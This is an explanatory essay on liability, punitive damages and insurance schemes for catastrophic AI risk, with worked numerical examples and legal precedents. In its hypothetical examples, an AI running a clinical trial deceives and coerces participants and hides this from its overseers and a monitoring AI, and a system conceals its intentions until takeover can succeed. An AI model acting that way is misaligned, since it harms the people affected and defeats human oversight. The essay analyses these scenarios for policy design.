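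In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil, who had discussed the formula with Hanson, explains that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts that it would limit their discretion much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. For example, a court would have to decide whether a system that wrote part of its successor's training code was improving itself. He also sees no good reason to give all eight conditions the same weight. Two accidents that caused the same harm and met the same three conditions would lead to the same damages under the formula, even if one carried a 2% risk of catastrophe and the other a 0.002% risk.

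### Weil's formula

Weil bases the extra damages on the size of the risk. His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average, which makes the expected harm $2 billion. The court divides the $2 billion among the participants, and each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

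Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

- N is the expected harm from outcomes too large for the developer to compensate.
- CP is the harm the plaintiff suffered, and CT is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. Dividing one by the other gives the plaintiff's share.
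- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the uncollectable risk. If precautions that halve the first also halve the second, EP is 1. If they reduce the second by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this figure across all the compensable harms.

In the failed worm example, we can treat the owners of the damaged computers as a single plaintiff. Without a safety programme, the developer ran a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm, so N is $4 billion. CP is $10 million, so if the small outbreak had an 80% chance of happening, the expected compensable harm was $8 million. EP and EA are equal because there is no other kind of accident to consider. The award is then $4 billion × 10/8, or $5 billion. An 80% chance of paying $5 billion costs the developer $4 billion on average, which equals the expected harm of the catastrophe.

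The same developer would owe $20 billion if the small outbreak had only a 20% chance. The rarer near misses are, the more the developer owes for each one.

Weil's post defines CT as expected harm but later treats it as the harm the system actually did. If CT is actual harm, the award would be $4 billion no matter how unlikely the outbreak had been, and a developer that faced a 20% chance of an outbreak would expect to pay only $800 million. The clinical trial example has the same problem, since $2 billion covers the whole risk only if the trial was certain to go wrong. A court that wants to charge for all of the risk has to use expected harm.

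The last part of the formula puts more of the charge on accidents that resemble the catastrophe. Suppose half of the developer's expected compensable harm comes from small worms and half from a chatbot that invents refund policies. Suppose also that halving the harm from worms would halve the risk of catastrophe, while halving the harm from refund mistakes would reduce it by a tenth. The formula then charges about $3.3 billion of the $4 billion to the worms and $0.7 billion to the refund mistakes. Without this adjustment, a refund mistake would cost the developer as much as a worm that did the same damage, although preventing it would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less.

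Weil still defends the general approach. Harvard College (2026) listed a February talk where he was to present punitive damages for uninsurable risks, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance. A version of his original paper is due in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, according to a footnote by Ramakrishnan.

### How common near misses would have to be

The scheme works only if near misses are likely enough, because a developer can't pay more than it has for any one of them. The table shows what the $5 billion developer would do if each near miss cost it everything it had. It assumes that a safety programme reduces near misses and the catastrophe in the same proportion, and it excludes what the developer would pay after the catastrophe. The figures are this reference's calculations, not Weil's.

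| How many times as likely a near miss is as the catastrophe | Chance of a near miss without a programme | Equivalent amount at stake | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $5 billion | Basic |
| 5 | 10% | $25 billion | Advanced |
| 7.5 | 15% | $37.5 billion | Comprehensive (just breaks even) |
| 40 | 80% | $200 billion | Comprehensive |

Near misses therefore have to be at least 7.5 times as likely as the catastrophe to make the comprehensive programme worthwhile. For the developer to be charged for the whole $200 billion, near misses have to be 40 times as likely, which means an 80% chance of one if the developer has no programme. For a $500 billion catastrophe, no frequency of near misses would be enough, because the expected harm without a programme would be $10 billion and the developer can never pay more than $5 billion.

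The richer the developer, the less frequent near misses have to be for extra damages to make it face the full cost of a catastrophe. A developer worth $50 billion would face the full cost of the $200 billion catastrophe if near misses were four times as likely as the catastrophe itself. For a $5 trillion catastrophe and a company worth $852 billion, as OpenAI was in March 2026, near misses would have to be about six times as likely.

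The awards would far exceed the harm done. The small developer would lose everything because of an accident that did $10 million of damage, and each participant in the clinical trial would receive 200 times what the injury cost. Weil would let a legislature send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Hanson likewise said in 2024 that victims should not receive most of the extra money. The developer's incentives are the same whoever gets it, although victims need some share to make suing worthwhile.

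### Catastrophes without warning

Weil accepts that his scheme fails for any risk that is unlikely to produce near misses. Developers and their insurers will not expect to pay extra damages if they are confident that no small accident will come before the catastrophe.

The accidents don't have to happen, though, as long as developers expect them. In the best case, developers would be so careful that no court ever awarded damages. Filan replies that ten cases would still be better than one, because some victims don't sue and juries vary.

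Weil gives several reasons to expect near misses. A system may try to take control but be too weak to succeed. It may have a narrow goal, such as finishing the clinical trial, that doesn't require it to avoid detection afterwards. Or it may be capable of causing a catastrophe but fail by chance. Filan worries that very capable systems will either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil admits he doesn't know how likely accidents of different sizes are. But he thinks that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might, so a developer would still have a reason to guard against that kind of failure.

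This is more reassuring for some kinds of disaster than for others. Criminals release many worms that do some damage and then stop spreading, so smaller worms would probably precede a catastrophic one. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 may also have been a near miss, if the company's losses were of a kind that courts compensate. But a terrorist who tries to make a pathogen with a model's help and fails may injure nobody, even if he comes close to succeeding, and then there is no plaintiff to receive damages. An AI system that hid its intentions until it was sure to succeed would give no warning. Hanson reasons that there are more ways to fail partly than completely, but a system that chooses when to act could avoid most of the partial failures, so his argument is weak here.

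### Preventing only the small accidents

Weil told Filan he worries that a developer might also find a cheap way to stop near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. In principle, his formula accounts for this. If near misses become half as common, CT halves and the award for each one doubles, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay the same unless it eliminates near misses completely.

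This answer works only if the developer can pay the larger award. Suppose near misses are 40 times as likely as the catastrophe, and the $5 billion developer can buy a filter for $20 million that catches 95% of crude worms but no sophisticated ones. With the filter, near misses are only twice as likely as the catastrophe. The formula then raises the award from $5 billion to $100 billion, but the developer can still pay only $5 billion.

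| | Comprehensive programme, no filter | Advanced programme with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | $200 million | $70 million |
| Expected punitive damages | $200 million | $50 million |
| Developer's total | $400 million | $120 million |
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm to the public | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |

The developer saves $280 million by buying the filter and the weaker programme, while expected harm to the public rises by $800 million. A developer that could pay the $100 billion would have no reason to buy the filter. The scheme is therefore easiest to evade for poorer companies, whose behaviour most needs to change.

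Liability already gives developers a reason not to look for risks or disclose them. An award hundreds of times larger than the harm would strengthen that reason and give developers more reason to hide accidents. They could sometimes succeed, because an injured person usually knows about the injury but may not know that an AI system caused it.

### Estimating a small risk

N is the hardest term in the formula to estimate. Weil suggests that experts list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe and test it for each. For the worm, they might estimate a 40% chance that the model was capable of writing it and, if so, a 5% chance that a criminal would get it to. Multiplying the two gives the 2% in the example. The sum over all the listed pathways is a lower bound, since the experts will have missed some.

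The court would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at the time of training or release, given what the developer knew or should have known. Weil writes in his post that the accident can help experts decide which pathways to study, but should not change their estimates of how likely those pathways were. In the interview, he says juries can learn a little more from the accident, because the way a system failed can show what its developer should have known. A jury may find it hard to use the accident for that purpose without letting hindsight raise its estimate of the risk, especially after hearing from injured people.

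Expert testimony could also give the jury very little guidance. If one side's witness estimates the risk at one in ten and the other's at one in ten thousand, N could be anything from $20 million to $20 billion. Weil answers that individual awards can be inaccurate as long as juries do not consistently award too much or too little, because developers respond to the average. But this holds only if developers can pay the larger awards. Suppose the right award is $5 billion, and juries award $1 billion half the time and $9 billion the other half. The average award is correct, but the developer with only $5 billion pays $3 billion on average. Juries may well also consistently award too much or too little, because people misjudge tiny probabilities.

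Weil also points out that regulators, charities and anyone else who spends money on reducing AI risk must roughly estimate its size. He thinks a jury is better placed than a regulator to make that estimate, because it does so after a particular system has failed in a particular way. A regulator also needs to know which precautions work, while a jury can leave that to the developer.

But a regulator can often use a much rougher estimate. The basic programme in the example costs $10 million, so it is worth requiring if it removes as little as 0.005 percentage points of risk. An official who was sure it removed at least that much could require it without deciding whether the full risk was 2% or 0.2%. A jury using Weil's formula would have to choose a figure, and the award would be ten times larger at 2% than at 0.2%.

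Weil would welcome a simpler formula based on quantities that juries could estimate reliably, and he thinks a legislature could write one into law. In 2024, though, he did not think anyone knew enough to design one.

### Malice, recklessness and the Constitution

Current American law reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so most near misses would not qualify. A developer that had merely underestimated the risk would not owe punitive damages.

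Weil argues that the requirement makes no sense if the purpose of punitive damages is deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell argued that damages should rise when wrongdoers often escape liability. If only one victim in four sues, for example, each one who sues should receive four times the value of their harm. This reasoning does not depend on the defendant's state of mind, and Weil extends it to harm that has not happened. Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's argument in the more than twenty years since they made it, and Weil does not expect courts to adopt his. One reason he gives is that many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which someone who took reasonable care does not deserve.

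State legislatures could remove the requirement by statute, but not the limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution's due process guarantee. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million of compensatory damages. It said few awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, though it did not set a fixed maximum. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial and 500 to 1 for the $5 billion award for the failed worm.

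If extra damages were limited to nine times compensation, the developer would pay at most $100 million for the failed worm, including the $10 million of compensation. Even if near misses were 40 times as likely as the catastrophe, this would be equivalent to having only $4 billion at stake, and the developer would buy the basic programme. The limit matters less for larger accidents. If the near miss did $500 million of damage, a court could take the developer's entire $5 billion without exceeding the limit.

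Weil notes that some precedents support punitive damages that are high multiples of actual damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and said that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. This would rule out punishment for the potential harm to nearly everyone the catastrophic worm would have hurt, because they are outside the lawsuit over the failed one.

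Weil thinks a statute could solve much of the due process problem, because developers would know in advance what they might have to pay. That would address the complaint that a huge award is unfair because nobody could have predicted it, but it would not clearly address the objection in *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to make the extra sum a civil penalty owed to the state. It would then no longer be punitive damages for a private plaintiff, although the Constitution separately forbids excessive fines.

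## Compulsory insurance and liability shared among developers

Extra damages after near misses work only if small accidents come before the large one. With compulsory insurance, a developer can be made to pay for the risk before any accident happens. The developer pays a yearly premium, and the insurer promises victims money that the developer could never raise itself. Trout describes this as drawing the expected losses forward and spreading them over time.

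Suppose a law limits the $5 billion developer's liability for a catastrophe to $40 billion and makes it buy insurance for the full amount. An insurer whose premiums only cover its expected losses would charge a developer with no safety programme 2% of $40 billion, or $800 million, which is $80 million a year when spread evenly over ten years. With the comprehensive programme, the premium would be $4 million a year. The table shows total premiums over ten years, in millions of dollars, for an insurer that can tell which programme the developer has and for one that can't.

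| Safety programme | Cost | Premiums, insurer can tell | Total, insurer can tell | Premiums, insurer can't tell | Total, insurer can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Basic | 10 | 400 | 410 | 800 | 810 |
| Advanced | 50 | 200 | 250 | 800 | 850 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 40 | 240 | 800 | 1,000 |

The developer buys the comprehensive programme if the insurer can see which one it buys, and no programme if the insurer can't. In the second case, insurance makes the developer more dangerous, a problem economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, it would have bought the basic programme to protect its own $5 billion, but now the insurer bears the loss. Even a premium that doesn't depend on care usefully discourages release, because the developer must expect to earn more than $800 million to go ahead, compared with $60 million without insurance.

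The cover has to exceed $37.5 billion to make the comprehensive programme worthwhile, the same threshold as for the amount at stake. If victims could also take the developer's own $5 billion, $32.5 billion of cover would be enough.

The developer would not buy such a policy voluntarily, so a law has to require it. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's (2019) study of drilling as evidence that such a requirement can improve outcomes. Besides adjusting its price, an insurer can inspect the developer or refuse coverage until the developer adopts a particular precaution.

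### The American nuclear scheme

The best-known precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because electricity companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance. The Act makes reactor owners carry insurance and limits what they can owe the public after an accident. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums:

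- The owner of each site buys $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell.
- If the damage exceeds $500 million, all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million each. This charge is called a retrospective premium, and it can raise about $15 billion.
- A 5% surcharge on the retrospective premiums brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
- The owners owe nothing above that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims more, and the Act does not say where the money would come from.

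After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims can recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. Victims may have to wait for payment, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, and collecting the full charge would take over six years.

No accident has yet used the second layer. The largest claims followed Three Mile Island, where insurers paid about $71 million, roughly half the private cover then available. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A larger accident could easily exhaust the scheme. The damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed $90 billion, according to press reports. The Congressional Research Service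 calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors on one site, would be $47.8 billion.

Other countries plan for much less compensation. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government at least €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

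In the AI example, $16.3 billion is more than the $8 billion needed to make the advanced programme worthwhile and less than the $37.5 billion needed for the comprehensive one. But an owner that causes a nuclear accident bears only part of the $16.3 billion. An owner with one reactor has $500 million of insurance, for which it pays premiums, and owes at most $166 million in retrospective charges. The owners of the other 94 reactors pay the rest. An AI developer with only $666 million at stake would buy no safety programme.

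Reactor owners have much more to lose than the retrospective charge, including the reactor itself. The charge mainly gives them a reason to worry about one another's reactors.

### What the scheme does for safety

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells the first layer, can apparently tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. Its engineers inspect sites to set premiums and recommend ways of preventing losses, according to its *Engineering for Safety*. Trout reports that the inspection ratings correlate with the regulator's findings and with a safety index that INPO, the industry's inspection body, usually keeps private.

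The pool has also judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's latest estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A later comparison with actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

However, accurate ratings have little effect on an owner's costs. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, so even doubling it would be a small expense for a power company. If insurance improves safety here, it probably does so more through inspections and advice than through price.

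It may also help because an owner that left INPO could lose the insurance it needs to operate. The regulator requires owners to insure their sites for at least $1.06 billion of clean-up costs, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited sells that insurance. The company is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and it requires them to join INPO.

No one knows how much safer the whole arrangement has made reactors, because the insurers, INPO and the regulator all inspect the same plants. The retrospective charge did not lead owners to police one another at first. Congress added it in 1975, at a far lower level than today's, but the owners set up INPO only after Three Mile Island.

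### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics say the cap protects the industry from part of the cost of its worst accidents. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), argues that this protection is a subsidy even if no accident has ever exceeded the cap. If the government paid for his car insurance, he points out, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) put it as high as $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error in that work and got a figure about one-tenth as large. When the cap was about $10 billion, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at roughly $600,000 and warned against treating this as precise. It added that even a figure ten times higher would raise the cost of electricity from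 a new plant by only about 1%.

Heyes distrusts the first two estimates, one of which is his own. Both infer the cost of very large accidents from the premiums for small ones, which assumes that insurers know the true risk, and he doubts that anyone does. The insurers' success in predicting core damage doesn't remove this doubt, because the cap means they never have to price the most expensive accidents.

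He also expects a cap to make owners less careful, though he acknowledges little or no hard evidence about this. Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that a firm has more at stake than before if the law sets the cap well above what the firm could pay and requires it to insure up to that level.

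This defence works for small developers but not for the largest ones. A $16.3 billion cap would more than triple the amount at stake for a developer worth $5 billion. For a company worth $852 billion, it would remove most of the liability for a $200 billion disaster, and the company would buy the advanced programme instead of the comprehensive one. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would make AI developers do less without making them more careful, because the precautions they can buy are limited. A cap at that level would avoid the problem, but private insurers could not cover nearly that much.

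### Trout's mandate

In a 2025 article, Trout proposes insurance for AI developers that would resemble the nuclear scheme. His employer sells AI insurance. He states that the company did not fund the research, but a law requiring developers to buy insurance could enlarge its market.

Trout's mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength, and the policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer could not use a pure captive, an insurance company that it owns and that insures nobody else. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives, and Trout expects that they would otherwise insure themselves, which would move money within the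 same company and bring in no outside inspector.

He contrasts this with a broad mandate for about $100 million of cover. Many insurers would compete to sell these policies, and they would exclude the worst risks and wait to see what losses occurred. They would have little reason to study catastrophes because they could lose only a small amount on each policy.

No ordinary insurer is likely to sell $2 billion of the cover Trout wants, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Either body would almost certainly be the only seller, which he considers an advantage. When insurers compete, one that pays to make its customers safer may lose those customers to a cheaper rival that benefits from the work, while a single insurer keeps the savings. A mutual could also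 borrow engineers from its members, who have most of the relevant expertise.

Under negligence, a monopoly insurer can have an incentive to discourage safety research. In practice, courts judge carelessness largely by what the industry normally does, so the insurer could keep damages low by keeping normal precautions cheap. Research that raised the standard would cost it money. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works better with strict liability. He would also make the developer the only party liable for these catastrophes, so that several insurers did not have to cover the same event.

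The law would have to define that event in advance. Trout's 2024 paper suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the technical cause and the type of weapon or infrastructure involved. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much insurance cover should apply at different levels of severity. A release of radiation is much easier to recognise than a developer's contribution to a criminal's computer worm.

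The required cover is also small compared with the cover needed in the running example. Premiums on $2 billion would make only the basic programme worthwhile. Even the $20 billion that commercial insurers might be able to provide would be enough for the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one. The nuclear pool, after nearly seventy years of experience, insures each site for $500 million, 1.3% of the $37.5 billion that would make the comprehensive programme worthwhile.

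For a developer worth hundreds of billions, $2 billion of insurance hardly changes the amount at stake. Insurance might still help if the company's leaders were too optimistic. The developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and an annual premium is harder to ignore than a disaster that may never happen. The insurer's inspectors could also insist on precautions, whatever the size of the policy. Inspection is the stronger argument for the mandate, but it depends on the inspectors knowing which precautions to require.

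### Making developers pay for one another

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, the developer that caused a catastrophe would pay first, and if it ran out of money, the rest of the industry would have to cover what it still owed. State funds that pay customers of failed insurance companies work similarly. Friedman hopes that developers would then inspect one another, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer.

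Suppose the $5 billion developer causes $200 billion of harm and four rivals, each worth $100 billion, divide the remaining $195 billion equally. Each rival owes $48.75 billion, and the victims receive full compensation. The small developer still buys only the basic programme, because it loses the same $5 billion as before. But upgrading it to the comprehensive programme would cost $190 million and lower the risk by 0.9 percentage points. This would save each rival about $439 million in expected payments, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole upgrade.

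Each rival would rather have another pay for the upgrade, which becomes a serious problem as the group grows. If twenty rivals shared the $195 billion, each would save only about $88 million from the upgrade. None would pay for it alone, although together they would save nearly $1.8 billion. The small developer might also delay buying precautions, hoping richer companies would pay for them.

Rival developers would need access as well as a motive to monitor one another. They have good reason to keep their models and plans from competitors, and a duty to pay for a rival's damage does not by itself give them a right to inspect its work or stop a release. A mutual insurer with its own inspectors could reduce both problems, since members would share the cost and the inspectors could keep secrets.

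Friedman would divide the bill according to each developer's riskiness, which he suggests estimating from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. He argues that developers would become safer to reduce their shares. But these figures mostly measure the scale of a developer's activity, so a company that bought the comprehensive programme would owe as much as an equally large company that bought no programme, unless the formula also included safety inspection results.

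Another danger is that developers allowed to agree on safety practices could use the same meetings to collude to delay competing products or set requirements that newcomers cannot afford. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under American competition law, but would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would make useful agreements easier, but a court or regulator would then have to decide which agreements were really about safety.

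The companies could also cooperate against victims. Friedman accepts that his scheme has little effect unless courts first hold the responsible developer liable. Because its rivals would have to pay most of the damages, they would have a strong reason to help it deny that its model caused the harm, and they employ many of the best expert witnesses.

Friedman also discusses making the other developers pay before the responsible developer is bankrupt, in case its collapse would interrupt important safety work or let less scrupulous companies buy its technology. This weakens the responsible developer's own incentive. If a $50 billion developer had to pay only the first $20 billion, it would buy the advanced programme instead of the comprehensive one. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans to the responsible developer, which would restore some of its incentive if it survived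 long enough to repay them.

### The record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would improve AI safety. Their paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draws on the record of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures. As Trout summarises their case, cyber insurers struggle to price an individual company's risk, and they set premiums mainly by facts that are easy to check, such as the company's size and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be at least as difficult to price.

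Cyber insurance has still been profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses and the WannaCry attack about $60 million, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to normal. Trout attributes the rise to criminals exploiting the pandemic and the move to working at home. He takes this record as evidence that insurers price the risk reasonably well across all their customers.

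This does not answer Schwarcz and Wolff, because an insurer can profit by charging every company of a given size the same premium, like the insurer in the table that can't tell one safety programme from another. Its customers would then have no reason to buy a better safety programme. Cyber insurers also protect their profits with exclusions and low coverage limits, so their record is weak evidence of how they would handle a $200 billion loss.

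Trout replies that insurers can require a precaution even when they can't price it. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which makes people prove their identity in more than one way. An AI insurer might similarly require defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. He adds that crude premiums can still discourage companies from deploying too much AI too quickly. Both replies are reasonable, but a requirement works only when someone already knows which precaution is effective. For catastrophic misuse, developers and insurers may disagree mainly about which precautions are effective.

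Insurers can also make it harder to learn from accidents. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2022) examines how lawyers' efforts to keep breach investigations confidential get in the way of better security. An AI insurer might save more by helping a developer hide what went wrong than by helping it prevent the next accident. Trout thinks strict liability would reduce this temptation, because a developer could no longer escape payment by concealing its carelessness. A developer could still gain, however, by concealing that its model was involved.

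Insurers have done worst with dangers they had not thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks led to $32.5 billion of claims, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago soon had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. AI catastrophes have been discussed at length, so insurers probably won't overlook them entirely, but they may still set premiums without considering the particular disaster that happens.

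### What developers could buy

In 2025, brokers generally expected developers' ordinary business insurance to cover common problems, such as copyright claims or a chatbot's false statements, although few policies mentioned AI. As losses grew, more insurers began writing AI exclusions into their contracts. In November 2025, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, was preparing generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

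Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A worm that disabled hospitals and ports could fall under the infrastructure exclusion. Policies also limited what the insurer would pay for a single error, however many people sued over it.

Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover at an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the amount covered. He expected the market to fail for sums much above $500 million. A nuclear site with one reactor pays about 0.2%. At 6%, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million a year, while the expected loss in the running example would be at most $0.6 million. Nearly all the premium would pay for the insurer's uncertainty. A safety programme would therefore save the developer little unless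 it convinced the insurer that the risk was small.

Some of the missing money could come from investors through catastrophe bonds, which have covered billions of dollars of storm and earthquake risk since the 1990s. Investors put money in a protected account and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends. Many bonds pay out automatically when a measurement such as wind speed passes a set level, which avoids long arguments about the size of the loss.

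For AI, a bond could pay out after a computer failure that affected a certain number of hospitals. But investors and the developer might argue over whether the developer's model had caused it. Investors would also need independent inspections before they could offer a safer developer a lower rate. And if the rate were fixed for three years, a developer that released a much more dangerous model in the second year would pay nothing extra until it sold a new bond.

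## Liability shields, rules before release, and the laws proposed since 2024

Compulsory insurance would give a small developer more to lose. A liability shield does the opposite by freeing developers that meet stated conditions from some or all damages. Supporters of shields worry that lawsuits will drive useful products off the market and that juries judge rare disasters unfairly. They also argue that businesses could settle many risks by contract. Some people would rather prevent disasters with safety rules that apply before release. Since 2024, lawmakers have proposed shields, new rights to sue and rules before release, sometimes in the same bill.

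### The vaccine precedent

The best-known American argument for a liability shield comes from childhood vaccines. Between 1978 and 1981, families filed nine product liability suits against makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. As a result, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

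Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation scheme. Families must claim from a federal fund before they can sue a manufacturer, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. In return, manufacturers owe nothing for unavoidable side effects of a properly made vaccine that carried proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the Court read this to bar all claims that a vaccine was badly designed.

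The vaccine scheme gives victims compensation from a fund in exchange for their right to sue, and the government has to license a vaccine before doctors can use it. An AI liability shield with neither a compensation fund nor a licensing requirement would copy only the part that helps manufacturers. The tax that pays for the vaccine fund is also the same for safer and more dangerous vaccines, so it compensates victims but doesn't reward manufacturers for taking more care.

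A similar fund for AI would struggle with a catastrophe. The vaccine scheme pays $250,000 for a death. At that rate, 40,000 deaths would cost $10 billion, compared with $200 billion if courts awarded $5 million for each. The fund would be easier to finance than court awards, mainly because it would pay each family much less.

Vaccine makers also faced many individual claims over a product they sold in large numbers at a low price. The closest parallel in AI is a large number of lawsuits over medical advice or chatbot conversations. A shield that applies only to catastrophes would not block any of those lawsuits, so the vaccine precedent gives it little support.

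### Judging a disaster after it has happened

People who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city that could have paid for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who judged it after a flood thought the city had been negligent.

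Suppose a precaution would cost an AI developer $300 million and remove 0.1 percentage points of risk from a $200 billion catastrophe. The precaution would prevent $200 million of expected harm, which is less than its cost, so leaving it out is reasonable. After the catastrophe, a jury might believe that the precaution would have removed a full percentage point of risk, worth $2 billion, and find the developer negligent.

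This is unfair to the developer, but it doesn't necessarily lead to wasted precautions. A jury that found fault after every catastrophe would in effect be applying strict liability. A developer that expected this would still not spend $300 million on the precaution, because it would save only $200 million in expected damages. Unpredictable juries are more of a problem, because if the precaution improved the developer's chances in court, the developer might buy it for that reason alone.

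Hindsight bias is therefore a better argument against a negligence rule than against liability in general. It is also a weak argument for a liability shield that excludes reckless developers, because a jury would still have to decide after the disaster whether the developer had been reckless.

### Risks that a contract can settle

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that contracts can deal with many AI risks. A bank and a developer can agree on who will pay if an AI model makes an accounting error. If the bank can catch such errors for $1 million a year and the developer would have to spend $10 million to prevent them, both can gain by making the bank responsible and lowering the price. A court that always held the developer responsible could waste up to $9 million a year.

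The argument depends on both sides being able to negotiate. A consumer who clicks through a page of terms has little chance to negotiate, and a hospital that never dealt with the developer has none. Ball still accepts a role for liability in catastrophes. In a draft federal AI law, Ball objects to a patchwork of state rules on how developers design, train, evaluate and release models, but preserves state contract law and common law, which includes most tort law.

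Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act also dealt with a relationship that contracts and professional duties already govern. It offered developers limited immunity when doctors, lawyers and other professionals used their tools. PYMNTS quotes Lummis as saying that developers would have to disclose model specifications and that the professionals would remain responsible for their advice. A doctor can check a suggested diagnosis before acting on it, but nobody was in a similar position to check the worm before it reached the hospitals.

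Another objection is that liability takes time and money away from building better AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) raises this objection to two bills and warns that America could fall behind in the global AI race. Any effective safety measure uses resources, so the objection is sound only if the precautions are not worth their cost or if foreign rivals can avoid them. In the running example, the comprehensive programme costs $200 million and prevents $3.8 billion of expected harm.

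Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, answer calls for immunity by pointing to Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Many people credit it with making the modern internet possible, but Schonander and MacCarthy think it also allowed platforms to spread disinformation and endanger children. They don't want Congress to repeat that mistake with AI. Section 230 also shows that an early shield can last a long time, since courts have only recently begun to find ways around it.

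### Illinois's offer of immunity

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois. It offered developers immunity in return for publishing how they manage risk. According to its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the immunity would cover "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A model also had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways:

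- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through conduct, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it

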